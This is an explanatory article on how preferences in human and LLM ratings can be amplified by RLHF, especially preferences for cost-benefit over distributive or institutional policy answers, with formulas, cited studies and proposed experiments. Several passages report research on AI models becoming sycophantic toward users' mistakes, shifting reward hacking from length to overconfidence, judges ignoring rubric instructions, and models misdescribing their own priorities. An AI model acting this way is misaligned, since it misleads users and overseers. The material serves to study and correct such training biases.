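The user's position often decides whether an institutional answer is useful. Chater and Loewenstein were writing for people who advise governments, but someone who asks an AI model how to spend less on commuting probably can't rewrite state law. That person will get more use from knowing when the charge is lower than from an account of who sets it. A councillor asking about the same charge needs the institutional account. Raters who prefer the individual remedy for the commuter's question are judging it well, so it would be a mistake to count their choice as a bias against institutions.

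Institutional claims can also be hard to test. An analyst can attribute the charge's failure to powerful opponents or its success to powerful backers, so the explanation fits either outcome and doesn't help the resident predict which to expect. "Powerful interests will resist" deserves a low mark for this reason, while a rater can check "the plan needs eight of fifteen council votes and has five." Cost-benefit answers can be just as empty when they give a total without its assumptions, though a number at least commits the author to a specific claim.

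Distributive answers are more likely to seem partisan. In Stantcheva's estate tax survey, 64% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans considered wealth inequality a serious problem. An answer that assumed it was serious would start from a premise that most Republicans in the survey didn't share. If Republican raters marked the answer down, they might be objecting to that premise rather than to the estimate of who loses.

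Stantcheva's videos suggest how a writer could reduce that risk. They explained the effects of taxes without taking a position on whether taxes should rise, and the redistribution video's effect on policy views did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an answer about the city charge, the writer could likewise report that poorer residents would lose $25 million and let the reader decide how much that matters. The writer would still have to choose which groups to compare, and a resident who thinks drivers should pay for the roads they use might object even to that choice.

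## What do AI systems learn from these ratings?

A leaning that thousands of raters share can have a large effect on a model, even though one rater who marks down a distributive answer has almost none. Training makes high-scoring answers more common instead of matching the proportions in which raters chose them, so a model can come to routinely give the kind of answer that raters only slightly preferred.

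### From 54.4% to 85%

In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, jargon had a 54.4% win rate, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. Machines made most of those choices, but any feature with the same win rate would have the same gap.

The developer next trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training for reward alone can push a model into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Training looks for the model with the highest value of

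$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here *P* with the subscript "old" or "new" is the probability of answer *y* before or after training, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a share *p* of the original model's answers have some feature, and the feature adds *g* to an answer's reward. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by a fixed factor:

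$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{g/\lambda}$$

When *g* is 0.176 (the gap before rounding) and *λ* is 0.1, the factor is about 5.8. A feature that was in half of the answers ends up in 5.8 out of every 6.8, or about 85%. Other starting points and penalties give these results:

| Share before training | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
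| 50% | 54% | 85% | 97% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 79% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

With a penalty of 1, a model that starts with the feature in 50% of its answers ends at 54.4%, the rate at which the feature won comparisons. A penalty of 0.1 multiplies the effect of the gap by ten. At that penalty, if a model gave an institutional answer to 10% of policy questions and raters chose the alternative 54.4% of the time, the share of institutional answers would fall to just under 2%.

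These idealised figures assume that the reward model has learned the preference exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off. They also depend on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. A developer who doubled the rewards and kept the penalty at 0.1 would therefore get the last column of the table.

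The calculation also assumes that the feature is unrelated to an answer's other merits. Without that assumption, even the direction of the change can be different, because a few exceptional answers can outweigh a difference in averages, as Shapira and colleagues show. For example, suppose 99 in a hundred institutional answers score 0.18 below cost-benefit ones, and the other one scores a full point above those 99. Cost-benefit answers would still have the higher average and win most comparisons. But with a penalty of 0.1, training would turn an even split into about 97% institutional answers, nearly all of them the exceptional kind.

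Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not bias that raters share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that inconsistent raters tend to err in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. If they are right, tired raters might share a preference for the framing that is easiest to judge.

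### How much do real models amplify?

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change in behaviour, though the test doesn't confirm any particular size, such as 85%.

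Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured the size of this effect in a controlled experiment. They took survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another, along with questions that similarly divided people by education or religion. They wrote training sets in which one group's answers made up 0% to 100% of the examples, in ten-point steps, and trained three small open models on them.

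When the test questions were rewordings of questions in the training set, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data, by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 points depending on the model and the groups. That average couldn't have exceeded 25 points, because a model trained on a 90% majority, for example, can go only 10 points higher. On questions that the training set didn't cover, the models leaned the same way as the data but usually less strongly. A preference learned from answers about road pricing might therefore carry over to school funding in a weaker form.

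Part of the excess could come from the scoring, because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable option. A model that gave one group's answer a 60% probability on every question would count as choosing it every time. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, they still found amplification, but they warn that the ranking of training methods may change.

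The training method mattered more than the model. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. This was even though GRPO had no penalty in this experiment for departing from the original model, and the formula predicts that a model trained without one will end up giving only the favoured answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gives the model little more to learn from once most of the sampled answers agree. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in their data, so the 85% figure may be least reliable for the many current models that do this.

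*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The researchers wrote 9,453 pairs of answers in which one supported a position, such as more immigration, and the other opposed it. They always marked the same side as the winner, which is a far stronger signal than 54.4%. PPO, which trains against a reward model with a KL penalty as in the calculation above, hardly changed how often a small Llama model supported immigration. It had more effect when the researchers weakened the penalty. DPO, which learns directly from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support by 53 points when the model already leaned that way. When the pairs favoured the side the model rarely took, DPO moved it only partway toward that side.

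Amplification therefore occurs, but the formula predicts its size poorly. The same ratings can change a model very little or a great deal, depending on how the developer trains it.

### Counting the values in preference data

To predict what a model will learn from ratings, researchers first need to know what the ratings reward. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out in *Value Imprint*. They drew up seven categories of human value from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from a public collection of comparisons by Anthropic. A small language model trained on those labels classified about 410,000 texts in three collections. When people checked 500 of its labels, 84% were right.

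| Collection | Seeking information | Knowledge | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, labelled by people | 37.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Anthropic, chosen answers | 31.7% | 33.8% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, rejected answers | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 5.7% | 78.2% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 26.5% | 66.6% | 0.2% |

The remaining texts that people labelled were about duty and accountability (9.5%), civility and tolerance (7.6%), empathy (6.1%) and well-being and peace (5.9%). Obi and colleagues conclude that the collections favour useful information over social and democratic values.

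The audit can't show that this reflects a bias among raters. If raters had avoided answers about justice, that category would be rarer among chosen answers than among rejected ones, but its share is 1.76% in both. The labels seem to depend on the question, which is the same in both texts of a pair. Asking which branch of the military is largest counts as knowledge, and asking how to buy a slave counts as justice, whatever the quality of the reply. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the replies that differed.

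The other collections are even weaker evidence of raters' choices. Obi and colleagues used the answer in the same position from every WebGPT comparison, whether or not raters had preferred it, and the Alpaca collection has only one answer to each instruction. The shares are best read as a record of what people asked about.

That record still matters, because raters can't reward good reasoning about justice if hardly anyone asks for it. But the categories don't fit distributive analysis well. An answer explaining that poorer residents lose $25 million from the city charge would probably be categorized as knowledge.

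Bhatia and colleagues compared chosen answers with rejected ones, which the earlier audit had not done. They estimated whether the answers in two popular collections supported or opposed positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. In most pairs, the two answers took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. If the two answers also tend to share a framing, with most pairs containing two cost-benefit answers, raters rarely get to express a preference between disciplines.

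Other researchers have since sorted pairs by value to train models on one value at a time. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) selects pairs in which only one answer expresses a value such as honesty. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers six collections of pairs and 66 values. For each pair, a language model estimates the probability that a judge devoted to a given value would prefer one answer, prefer the other or have no preference. The same method could test for disciplinary framing if "explains who loses" and "explains who can block the plan" were added to the list of values.

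A list of values also has a weakness, because people can use the same word for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined what people from many countries wrote about the AI answers they wanted. Nearly everyone seemed to value truthfulness, but their definitions of it conflicted. People would probably disagree even more about what "fairness" means, given how respondents split over inheritance in Stantcheva's survey.

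### Style, omission and priority

A model trained on ratings that favour cost-benefit answers could change in three ways, which call for different tests:

| What the model learns | Its answer about the city charge | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A style | Still covers the losses of poorer residents, but with more numbers and headings | List the considerations in its answers before and after training |
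| A habit of omission | Leaves those losses out, although it knows about them | Ask it directly who loses |
| A changed priority | Mentions the losses but lets them count for less | Supply all the facts and ask for a recommendation |

If the answers in ordinary preference pairs differ mainly in style, a model trained on them will most likely learn a style. That style can be hard to separate from a framing. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four language models with the top-rated community reply to each of 11,565 posts asking for personal advice. The models used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" more than the community did, and almost regardless of the topic. The coefficient of variation, which measures how unevenly the words were spread across topics, was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the community. A model that uses therapeutic language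 for every problem has a style, but it also frames every problem as a matter of feelings and relationships.

The same study comes close to testing what models leave out of their advice. Where the community told people to leave a relationship, the models recommended communication and working through problems. In one post, a partner tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top reply began by calling this "textbook abuse". Bluntness is this community's custom rather than a neutral standard, so a softer answer isn't necessarily worse, but someone in danger may need to hear that leaving is an option.

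In *DOCKET*, the model argued about what is right or fair far less often than people did, which also fits a habit of omission. But that study and the one on advice compare finished models with people, rather than the same model before and after training on ratings. The text the models first learned from could therefore explain the differences equally well.

Ratings could plausibly teach a model to leave out institutional analysis even if no rater dislikes it. If raters don't notice that an answer leaves out who can block the charge, the model earns no reward for including that information. Including it also makes the answer longer and harder to read, which may lower its ratings slightly, and training can amplify small differences in ratings.

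Evidence that training changes a model's priorities comes mainly from experiments whose data were designed to change them. Studies by Bhatia and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show that training can change which side a model takes on political questions when the training answers differ in which side they take. Ordinary ratings may also have this effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of standard preference data as minimal, but with one collection, neutral answers about abortion, immigration and climate change became less common under every training method, by between 5 and 24 points. Taking a side is also a cruder change than giving less weight to the losses of the poor.

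*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok prioritize social problems by having them divide a social budget for Spain and one for Germany. The models differed mainly in how widely they spread the money, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek adjusted their budgets little to suit each country. The study attributes the models' priorities to public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and healthcare. If that is right, the models learned these priorities from what people write about and would have them even without human raters.

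Asking a model about its values won't reliably reveal a changed priority. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values by how often models chose actions that reflected them in dilemmas, then asked the models which values mattered more. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.12 for GPT-4o and -0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models compared. With only 16 values, neither is clearly different from zero, but if the models had described their priorities accurately, the correlations should have been strongly positive. Both models are old now, but it is still safer to give a model the gains and losses from the city charge and see what it recommends.

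### When LLM judges replace people

Developers increasingly save money by having language models choose between answers. For *DSArena* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues built a site where 779 people submitted their own data and questions and compared the reports that two AI systems wrote in response. Three language models then judged 500 of the 2,038 comparisons. Each model agreed with the user 66% to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Only one user voted on each comparison, so it is unclear whether a second person would have agreed more often than the models did.

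| Chose the report with more | Users | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Uses of software tools | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that users look for the main findings, which charts make easy to see. The judges' written explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support more. In one comparison of reports on survival times, two judges praised a report for handling incomplete records properly and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user chose the other report, which had stronger charts.

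In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, but they had decided for themselves which report that was, so they were likely to choose it. Users chose it in 15 of the 37 comparisons (40.5%), which is consistent with choosing at random. Users also cited accuracy in 48.5% of the comparisons where they gave any reason.

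Replacing users with these judges might not help an institutional answer, such as an account of who controls the revenue. A dollar total is a clear finding that users can take in quickly, and judges can check the formal method behind it. An institutional answer has a less clear finding and less formal method to check. This is a guess, because the tasks were all data analysis and the reports didn't represent different disciplines.

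The gap between people and LLM judges also depends on the kind of text. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six LLM judges with human ratings of everyday AI answers. People gave more credit than the judges for length and for creative, engaging writing, and less for bold type. This is compatible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people dislike padding, since longer everyday answers often contain more information. The differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, although that sample was smaller.

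Language models may also overestimate how much readers want explicit reasoning. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked language models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the sites, popular answers stood out for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. Three of the four LLM judges did no better than chance at ranking real answers by popularity.

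Website votes measure popularity, though, and people behaved differently when asked to compare answers. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of answers, one real and one from an AI. The participants preferred the ordinary AI answers in 60.4% of pairs, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%. This fits Kyrychenko and colleagues' finding that people give higher scores to well-argued replies. It also means that developers can't substitute website votes for ratings, or the reverse.

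LLM judges can also exaggerate a majority preference because they are consistent. Suppose 60% of people prefer a cost-benefit answer, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. A judge that has learned what the majority likes might choose that answer 95% of the time. It would agree with more people than a typical person does, but the gap would be 2.94, about seven times as large, even before training amplified it. Adding more judges may not restore the lost disagreement, since Maia Polo and colleagues found that different judges depart from human ratings in similar ways.

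### Written principles and example answers

Ratings are one of several influences on a model's answers. Before a model learns from comparisons, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, and Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage influenced its positions most. When they trained a small Llama model on conversations with an older, cautious model, it became far more neutral about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training it on a different set of examples instead made it more supportive. The people who write or select the examples may therefore influence how a model frames a road charge more than the people who later compare its answers.

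Developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it updated in October 2026. A company can use such a document to write example answers, instruct raters or tell an LLM judge what to reward. Shapira and colleagues see feedback based on explicit rules as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. For example, a rule that policy answers should identify who loses would reward a distributive analysis even if raters found it tedious.

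Principles can't settle every choice in advance. A judge still has to decide whether one sentence about poorer residents is enough and whether the state's share of the revenue matters to this user. If an LLM judge makes those decisions, its own leanings affect them again. A model's leanings can also spread to other models in less obvious ways. Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to mathematics problems and other questions that didn't ask for opinions, and the small models still picked up some of the larger model's political and religious leanings.

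Teaching a model a new principle may also require undoing what it learned in earlier training. In the same experiments, training a model further to imitate a balanced set of answers removed its leaning towards one party. DPO on a balanced set barely changed the leaning, and a strongly partisan model became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other side. If raters have already taught a model to prefer cost-benefit answers, showing it equal numbers of each framing may not be enough to remove that preference.

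## How can framing be separated from quality in a rating?

Before correcting a preference for cost-benefit answers, a developer has to know that raters prefer the framing itself and aren't simply choosing the better answers. Ordinary ratings can't show this, because answers that differ in framing usually differ in accuracy, length and style too. An experiment could, but it would have to be larger than most studies of AI ratings.

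### Twelve answers to each question

Writers would prepare 12 answers to each policy question, one for every combination of framing (cost-benefit, distributive or institutional), use of numbers (with or without) and prose style (plain or technical). All 12 answers would draw on the same checked facts and have about the same length and number of claims. A specialist in the relevant field would confirm that each answer is sound by that field's standards.

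The raters would be economists, lawyers, sociologists and people with no relevant training. The researchers can't randomly assign people to professions, but they can randomise which pairs each rater sees and which answer comes first. The main comparison would pair answers that differ in framing but share a format, such as a cost-benefit answer and a distributive answer that are both plain and include numbers.

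The simplest result is how often one framing beats another, averaged over the four formats. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes averages of this kind for experiments that vary several features of a text at once. The average alone could hide the cause, so the researchers would also look at each format and group of raters:

| When cost-benefit answers win | Likely explanation |
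|---|---|
| Only when both answers have numbers | One total is easier to use than several figures |
| Only in technical prose | Raters cope better with economists' terms than with other fields' |
| Only with economists | Raters apply their own field's standards |
| In every format and with every group | Raters prefer the content |

Some answers should also contain a deliberate flaw. For example, an institutional answer could name the wrong body as having the power to block the city charge. Suppose raters choose a sound answer over a flawed one with the same framing 80% of the time, and a cost-benefit answer over an equally sound institutional one 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps in reward are 1.39 and 0.18, so the framing affects the reward about an eighth as much as the flaw does.

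### Which answer should win?

The researchers would have to define relevance before anyone rates an answer. Otherwise they could later pick whichever definition makes the raters look biased or unbiased.

Researchers could ask the people a policy affects which answer best helped them understand what would happen to them. For the city charge, these people would include drivers, bus passengers and shop owners. If they chose the distributive answer 60% of the time and raters chose it 45%, the gap would be 15 points. Affected people can also be swayed by numbers and technical terms, so they should see the same randomised formats as the raters. Researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, which is itself a distributive judgement.

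The other option is to use past cases with known outcomes. Writers would base their answers on documents from before a city's decision, and readers would forecast whether the charge would start and how far traffic would fall. The best answer would be the one whose readers forecast most accurately. This test has a clear result, but it favours whichever framing suits the outcomes the researchers chose. It also works only with cases readers don't already know about.

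### How many choices would it take?

Even a slight preference is worth detecting, since training can amplify it. Suppose raters choose the cost-benefit answer 54.4% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent choices they need is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.544-0.5)^2} \approx 1{,}012$$

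Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). The variance of a choice between two nearly equal options is 0.5 × 0.5. Detecting a 60% preference would take only 196 choices.

Real choices aren't independent. A rater who likes economics will tend to choose it repeatedly, and some questions suit economics better than others. Researchers allow for such clustering by multiplying the sample by a design effect, as in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), where 48 test items shared each medical question. With clustering by both rater and question, the design effect is

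$$1 + (m_r-1)\rho_r + (m_q-1)\rho_q$$

where *m* with the subscript *r* or *q* is the number of choices per rater or per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between choices that share a rater or a question. Suppose each rater makes 10 choices, each question gets 50, and both correlations are 0.05. The design effect is then 3.9, and the experiment needs about 3,950 choices, from 395 raters on 79 questions.

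Extra raters can't make up for too few questions. With the same correlations and only 20 questions, statistical power couldn't exceed about 42%, however many people took part. Reaching 80% would require at least 51 questions.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much clustering can matter in real data. The researchers resampled existing ratings to simulate comparisons between AI models. In one collection, the same people had rated online comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. The increase is approximate because they tried only nine sample sizes.

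Comparing each of the three framings with the others would take nearly 12,000 choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid lay raters $1 per judgement, so this would cost about $12,000 before fees, and more if the answers were long. Comparing professions is harder because detecting that economists favour the cost-benefit answer by 4.4 points more than sociologists do takes about four times as many choices as detecting a 4.4-point preference in one group. Experts also cost more per hour, so a first experiment should probably test them only for large differences.

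### Rewriting an answer twice

The formats with and without technical terms could come from the rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for jargon. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed it to measure what reward models respond to. The method compares an answer's first rewrite with a second that reverses the change, and estimates the effect of the feature as

$$\text{average of } \left[R(\text{rewrite with the feature}) - R(\text{rewrite without it})\right]$$

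where *R* is the reward. In an experiment with people, the share who choose each version would replace the reward.

The second rewrite is necessary because language models make changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues showed this with film reviews by adding typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of -7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to -5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the reward. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the reward stayed at -5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel had no effect.

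Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60, but the proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Correcting typing errors satisfies the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions.

The errors from the two rewrites probably don't cancel out when a model rewrites a cost-benefit answer as an institutional one. The model has to add facts about councils and vetoes in one direction, where it may invent some, and delete them in the other. Any invented facts would then appear only in the institutional version. People should therefore write the three framings from the shared list of facts and use the rewriting method only for the formats.

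### Why is framing harder to isolate than jargon?

A reader can point to the jargon in a sentence. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) notes that it is reasonable to assume readers recognise a feature defined by specific words. But no particular word makes an answer institutional, so two careful readers could disagree about whether to call it that.

Framings also differ in their usual style. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the effect of a feature alone from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Estimating the isolated effect from existing text requires examples with and without the feature that are otherwise alike. The 12-answer design creates such examples, which are rare in existing text if nearly every cost-benefit answer has a dollar total and hardly any institutional answer does.

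The natural effect is sometimes more useful than the isolated one. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion and is hard to interpret without it. A cost-benefit answer with no numbers is similarly odd. A developer who wants to predict what a model will learn from ordinary ratings needs the natural effect, so the experiment should also include answers that economists, lawyers and sociologists wrote in their usual way. The controlled answers would then help explain any preference raters showed among the ordinary ones.

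Raters may also infer things the text doesn't say. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that telling people a country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about other things, such as where it is. Likewise, a rater who reads an economist's answer may assume that its author did more research, or that the city's council already supports the charge. The researchers could detect this by asking raters about such background facts and checking whether their beliefs differ depending on which answer they read.

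Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways to prevent such inferences. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details helped prevent inferences about those details and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which chance determined the feature tended to help with all background details, though it caused other problems. In the rating experiment, every question could include the council's position, and raters could read that a lottery had decided which considerations the author covered. The lottery might stop them from treating the framing as a sign of expertise, but it would also reveal what the experiment was about.

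### Retraining reward models on counterfactual pairs

If the experiment found a bias, a developer could try to train it out of the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features of presentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 of them. The reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%:

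| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -22.7 | -36.0 to -9.4 |
| Jargon | -17.0 | -31.1 to -2.9 |
| Length | -3.4 | -17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | -11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | -5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for flattery and list structure, though those increases could be noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because before the retraining the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed, so the method does little harm when the developer knows in which direction to correct the model.

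Which disciplinary framing should win depends on the question, so someone would have to decide this for each kind of question, using a standard like the ones above. Always marking the cost-benefit answer as the loser would teach a reward model to reject it even when the user asks for the total.

Retraining a reward model also can't correct the raters' judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues brought reward models closer to human choices on some features. But if people prefer a framing for poor reasons, a reward model that matches their choices perfectly will reproduce that preference.

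### Does the bias move elsewhere?

A model that can no longer earn reward from one feature may come to rely on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a small Llama model. The researchers trained it against a reward model and subtracted points for length. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs for each.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
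|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Optimisation pressure may have moved from length to confidence, but this is less certain because the rise in confidence was small and a strong length penalty might damage accuracy in other ways. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model.

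The accompanying proof shows that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to train a model with the corrected reward, or use that reward to select among a model's answers, and then check the results for other changes. The researchers found that none of 30 published attempts to reduce such biases reported enough to show it had succeeded. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on fixed pairs, so their results can't show whether a correction succeeded either.

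A developer who penalised dollar totals might get answers with more equations, or the same economics in more confident words. Rewarding distributive analysis might produce answers that mention fairness in every paragraph without identifying who loses. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. For disciplinary framing, developers should also track how many figures an answer contains, which groups it identifies as losing, and which institutions it names. Tracking more features reduces the risk, but the bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

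### Rubrics and the people who write them

The most direct way to give credit for a neglected framing is a rubric that requires raters to consider who loses from a plan and who can block it. The rubric works only if its author also specifies how to weigh the criteria against each other. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that without such a rule, the winner may be undetermined even when everyone agrees on the score for each criterion. For example, if one answer about the city charge estimates the net benefit and the other identifies the losers, the winner depends on which criterion counts for more.

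When a rubric doesn't say how to weight its criteria, LLM judges tend to apply a weighting of their own without saying so. Pan and colleagues gave six open models exact results for five criteria and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, it had followed the majority of criteria, which the instructions prohibited. A rubric with three economic criteria and one about who loses would therefore favour economics, even if its author didn't intend it. Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule, but reasoning can't supply a weighting that the author left out.

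The quality of the rubric matters too. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that LLM judges do better with rubrics people write for a specific question than with general rubrics or none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. A good rubric therefore needs human work on every question, which is expensive for a developer with thousands of questions.

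Some criteria are also harder to apply consistently. *Autorubric* (2026) reports 27.9% disagreement on criteria that called for critical analysis and about 15% on those that called for a list. Rubric writers who want consistent scores may therefore ask whether an answer "names three affected groups" instead of whether it "explains why the council might refuse". That choice would put institutional analysis at a disadvantage, though disagreement was even higher on quantitative criteria (36.7%, from only 30 judgements).

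People who write rubrics also have disciplines. An economist may give five points for a policy's net benefit and one for how that benefit is distributed, while a sociologist may do the opposite. A developer can have both write criteria, include people the policy affects, and publish the weights. The developer can also calculate the winner under each person's weights and accept a verdict only when every set of weights produces the same winner. This prevents one discipline from deciding by default, but it leaves many pairs of answers without a winner, often those on which the disciplines differ most.

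### Separate scores for clarity and relevance

Raters can be asked to score clarity and relevance separately, so that they can mark an answer as hard to read but important, but one judgement affects the other. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. These deserved low marks for relevance, but raters also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Raters also missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

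One way to limit this is to have different people score each quality. Those scoring relevance could see only a plain list of the claims. It might be better still to test people's understanding by asking them, after they read an answer, who would pay most and who could stop the charge. Such a test takes more preparation, and its questions again reflect somebody's view of what matters.

Scores could also save money. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, estimated that comparing four AI models would cost €169 with direct scores and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. These estimates are rough because they come from a pilot with five people per method. Pairwise comparison was also at a disadvantage because participants compared all 28 possible pairs of eight texts. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who didn't have to do this, were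 faster with pairwise comparisons than with rubrics. Popp and colleagues also learned things from interviews that the scores didn't show, so it would be worth interviewing a few raters about why they rejected an institutional answer.

### Panels that discuss their ratings

An economist, a lawyer, a sociologist and a resident who discussed an answer together could catch errors that any one of them would miss alone. For example, the lawyer could explain why the state's veto matters before the economist dismisses it as background. Nobody appears to have tested whether such discussion improves ratings of AI answers. The existing evidence comes from grant panels and food-safety inspectors, whose work is quite different.

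Discussion is also slow. Four people who spend ten minutes on one pair use 40 minutes of paid time, compared with about four minutes for one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' lay judgements. Discussion therefore makes most sense for writing rubrics and settling a sample of difficult pairs. Panellists should record their choices privately before and after they talk, so that the developer can see whether they learned something from the discussion or only agreed with the most confident member. Whoever selects the panel still influences the result, because a panel of mostly economists is likely to reach a different verdict from one of mostly sociologists.

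### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can keep each rater's choice rather than reduce the choices to a single verdict, because an average can hide disagreement between disciplines. If economists choose the cost-benefit answer 90% of the time and sociologists choose it 20% of the time, a panel with equal numbers of each chooses it 55% of the time. A panel whose members are all nearly indifferent could produce the same average. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices can't distinguish the two panels.

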